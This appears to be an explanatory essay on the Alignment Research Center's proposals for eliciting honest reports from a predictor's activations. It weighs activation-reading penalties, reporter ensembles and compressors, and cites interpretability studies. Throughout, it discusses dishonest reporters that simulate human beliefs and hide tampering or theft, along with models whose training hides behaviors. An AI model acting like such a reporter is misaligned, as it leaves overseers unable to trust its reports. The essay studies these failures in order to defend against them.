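A breaker needs only one conceivable predictor to defeat a proposal, so ARC's counterexamples don't show whether a penalty on reading activations would usually help or hurt. A commenter who had read a draft of ARC's report suspected that the penalty would hurt in one central case.

### An objection and ARC's reply

That case was the ontology mismatch, where it is long and awkward to translate the predictor's concepts into human terms but easy to predict that a person will say "the diamond is still there". The commenter argued that penalties on complexity, computation time and downstream activations would probably make things worse in this case, because all three would penalize the honest reporter more heavily. The commenter described the third penalty as rewarding reporters for requesting few activations, so the objection also applies to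 the contest entries. The commenter also wanted a reason to expect each penalty to help in worlds where the others had failed.

The ARC researcher who replied found the objection plausible for complexity and somewhat less plausible for computation time, but not very plausible for a good version of the downstream penalty or for time penalties that reward a reporter for reusing the predictor's own inference. A simulator has to wait for the footage before interpreting it, and the researcher could not easily see how translation could come later than that.

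This reply works within limits for a penalty on lateness. In the earlier example of the screen that rips, the translator's penalty was about 300 units plus whatever translating added, and the simulator's was at least 900 plus whatever inference in the human's model added. The translator has the lower penalty as long as translating adds less than 600 units more than that inference does, so the translation can be fairly awkward. However, this simulator waits for the footage, while the dishonest reporter in ARC's counterexample stops as soon as it is clear what people will believe.

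The commenter has the better argument about penalizing the number of activations, because the count doesn't depend on when the predictor computes them. If translation needs 5,000 activations and a simulator needs only a 40-activation summary of the footage, the penalty favors the simulator at every positive λ. Without the penalty, the two reporters would have the same loss, and training might produce either. A count therefore helps only if human concepts are fairly compact inside the predictor. The ARC researcher conceded that worst-case analysis is poorly suited to such questions, which require messier reasoning that draws on early experiments.

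### Heeding any alarm

Designers can limit the damage from a badly chosen penalty by not relying on it alone. Christiano and colleagues say that if they were given a powerful AI with very little time to prepare, they would train many reporters, using different combinations of regularizers and data, and treat a plan as suspect if any reporter described tampering. They reason that a reporter that does well in training and fails later has most likely learned something like human simulation. Its mistakes will then match what a person would have thought, so a report of tampering that a person would not have made deserves attention even if it comes from only one reporter.

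This partly answers the commenter. If a penalty on reading produces a human simulator, that reporter will miss a hidden theft, but the other reporters can still report it. The designers lose only the compute used to train one more reporter, which may be small compared with the compute used to train the predictor. The ARC researcher gave this as the main reason for wanting many kinds of penalty, and expected only a few combinations of penalties to reinforce one another within a single reporter.

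An ensemble helps more when its members fail for different reasons. Suppose each of ten reporters has a 20% chance of learning to translate. If those chances are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one does. If the same feature of the predictor makes all ten fail together, the chance stays at 20%. Penalties on the number of activations and on lateness are not fully independent, because a robber who settles what people will believe before he acts can defeat both.

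Rejecting every plan that any reporter flags also means rejecting some safe plans. If twenty reporters each wrongly flag 2% of safe plans, independently, the owner will reject about a third of them. Christiano and colleagues add that the rule fails if training rewards reporters for frightening answers or simply for disagreeing with one another.

The penalties they would try include the one on downstream activations, and combinations of the penalties on complexity, computation time and working with many predictors. They don't list counting activations, but the same reasoning makes it easy to add. They would also vary the data, with some extremely careful labels and some examples chosen to be hard for a simulator but easy for a reporter with information about what happened. They thought this might well work in practice for ontology mismatches, but would almost certainly break down for large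 models that run their own optimization internally, such as a search over plans.

### Extracting a translator from a dishonest reporter

A penalty could be useful even if it never produces an honest reporter. The hybrid reporter described earlier gives some false answers, but it contains a working translator, which it uses whenever its 3-activation check is inconclusive. Christiano and colleagues suggest that designers who knew about this shortcut could search for a translator that scores well when combined with it, and then remove the shortcut.

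Suppose the check settles half of the training scenes. The designers build it into the reporter and train only the part that handles the other half. If that part translates, the reporter reads 9 activations on average, as before. If it simulates a human by reading 400 activations, the average is 3 + 400/2 = 203. Training therefore favors translation, and once the designers remove the check, they have a reporter that translates every time.

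This depends on translation reading fewer activations than simulation whenever the shortcut fails. In the commenter's case, translation reads 5,000 activations and simulation reads 40, so the averages are 2,503 for a check followed by translation and 23 for a check followed by simulation. Training then favors the second, which leaves no translator to extract. The extraction plan can therefore fix shortcuts, but it doesn't help when honest answers require reading more of the predictor's activations than simulated ones do.

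The designers are also unlikely to know the shortcuts in advance, because these depend on the predictor, the training data and how people reason. ARC therefore turned to imitative generalization, which would have to find shortcuts at least as well as ordinary training does. Christiano and colleagues thought that people's existing knowledge might give imitative generalization an advantage.

### Compressing the predictor's state

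In the closest rival to these proposals, another model chooses what the reporter sees. The Alignment Research Center credited the idea to Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and to an entrant called "P". This model, the *compressor*, summarizes the predictor's whole state as Z. Training requires Z to contain enough information to answer a large set of questions. It also either makes Z as small as possible or penalizes the compressor when a reconstructor can predict the observations from Z. The hope is that a reporter that sees only Z will be too uncertain about what people would see to do better by simulating them.

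A penalty on reading can only include or exclude each activation, while a compressor can combine thousands of activations into a single value, such as the diamond's location. Honest answers then don't incur a large penalty merely because a concept is spread across many activations. A fixed set of activations fails when the predictor stores a claim in different places, but a compressor can find the claim and always put it in the same part of Z.

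In ARC's counterexample, the compressor itself simulates a person who saw the footage. It works out how probable that person would find each combination of answers, then encodes that distribution as efficiently as possible. Z then contains what people would believe, including their mistakes. This encoding is also substantially shorter than one that allows honest translation, because it leaves out everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to people.

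It is less clear that any model could compute this encoding. The simplest method goes through every possible world. Even if the compressor considers only combinations of answers, 20 yes-or-no questions have about a million combinations and 100 have about 10^30. ARC acknowledged that the scheme "really does seem to make a bad reporter's job harder". Some settings have approximations that take little compute, but the availability of one is a further pessimistic assumption. ARC expected the best compressor in practice to translate in some places and imitate people in others.

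That makes compression the more promising idea. A breaker can defeat a penalty on the number of activations just by describing a few activations that determine what people will believe. Defeating compression also requires an efficient way to encode those beliefs. But the compressor is another trained model that might be dishonest, and even a partly honest one could leave out the theft that matters.

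### How many neurons does an answer need?

Whether a reporter can answer honestly while reading few activations depends on how real networks store information. Christiano and colleagues considered the easiest case, in which a single neuron (a unit that produces one activation each time the network runs) records whether the diamond is in the room. A penalty on reading could lead the reporter to that neuron, and a person could also find it by looking through the neurons. Either method might instead pick out a neuron that records whether people *think* the diamond is there, though its connections to other neurons might reveal the difference. The hard cases are those in which a human concept is a very complicated function of the network's activations.

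Recent work suggests that fewer neurons in language models mix unrelated concepts than many researchers had concluded. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata examined the open language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. By this count, roughly 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata presents these as preliminary estimates that depend on what counts as one job.

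*Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who won a prize for a proposal in the activation-penalty family and is now at ARC, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

Even if Cammarata is right, a neuron with one main function can contribute to many answers, and one answer can depend on many neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that adds the name "John" to a model's output both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the Gospel writer John. A reporter that read only this neuron could detect that a John was involved, but not which one.

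Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A reporter may still be able to answer honestly from a few activations, because reading a fact can require fewer neurons than changing it. If a network holds ten copies of a fact, erasing it may require changing all ten, while a reporter needs to read only one. But if each neuron holds a different fragment, the reporter may need to read them all. The number of neurons that someone must change doesn't show which of these is true.

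Other studies measured how many neurons a model uses to predict text. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a model that activates only some of its subnetworks, called experts, for each token (a word or part of a word). When they turned off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran, its loss rose by only 2.9%. But 320 of the chosen experts' 4,096 neurons were still active, as inneratom-ai (2026) points out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*.

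inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model needs about twenty times as many neurons, and the penalty depends on the number, not the share.

If the number of activations needed for an honest answer grew at the same rate, a translator that reads 12 in a small predictor would read 240 in a large one. A 3-activation shortcut would then be worthwhile if it worked in just 1 training scene in 80, instead of 1 in 4. These experiments don't establish that the number grows this way, because a question about one diamond may involve only a small part of what the model needs to predict text.

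The result also depends on what the penalty counts. Researchers often train a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, to break activations into simpler features, because they assume neurons are a poor unit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give a description as sparse as the one these features give, so counting neurons doesn't necessarily put the honest reporter at a disadvantage. Another commenter on ARC's report suspected that common training techniques spread concepts over more neurons, and suggested training the predictor to be easier to interpret. ARC was open to changing the predictor's training but worried that this could make its predictions worse, since neurons that mix concepts may work better.

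### Do facts have predictable places?

If neurons have stable functions, a reporter can learn in advance which ones to read. Shone and Dunlap add that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which they tested by moving outputs from one layer to another. This is some evidence against a predictor that could store any fact anywhere.

However, a language model computes its neurons' activations again for every token. A neuron for theft might be active at the 40th token of one description and the 900th of another. A reporter could find the theft by reading that neuron at every token, but it would then read 1,000 activations in a 1,000-token text. This resembles ARC's example of a list of claims in which the relevant claim has no fixed slot.

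Finding background knowledge in stable locations also doesn't guarantee that conclusions about a particular robbery will have stable locations. During training, a model can store the fact of who wrote a Gospel, but the predictor has to work out for each scene whether someone has tampered with the camera.

### Do readings from a few neurons stay honest?

Proponents of the penalty hope that reporters that read fewer activations will also stay honest when people can no longer check them. In a related test, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons based on what activates them and what they add to the output, without training on labeled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels.

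A detector built without labels can't copy labeling mistakes. But whoever chooses the neurons could still pick one that tracks what looks harmful instead of what is harmful. People can also recognize most harmful text themselves, so detecting it is a poor test of honesty about things they can't see.

Hidden behaviors are closer to the SmartVault problem. Shone and Dunlap found that comparing each neuron in a further-trained model with the same neuron in the original helped an auditor find behaviors that the training had hidden. They also found that most of the methods they tested for making models forget dangerous knowledge appear to hide it instead of removing it, so a model's ordinary answers can be a poor guide to what it knows.

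A fair test of honesty needs a fact that the model uses and the experimenters know, but that the model's answers don't reveal. In *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models*, Conmy, Cywiński and Marks (2025) created such facts by training models to use a secret word, a secret instruction or the user's gender. They then tested whether various techniques, some of which use the model's internal state, helped an AI auditor guess the secret. This is a good setting for comparing reporters that read different numbers of activations, because the experimenters know what they planted. But the study compares extraction techniques, not reporters trained with and without a penalty on reading. Its secrets are also ordinary human concepts, so even a successful technique might fail on a predictor whose concepts have no short translation.
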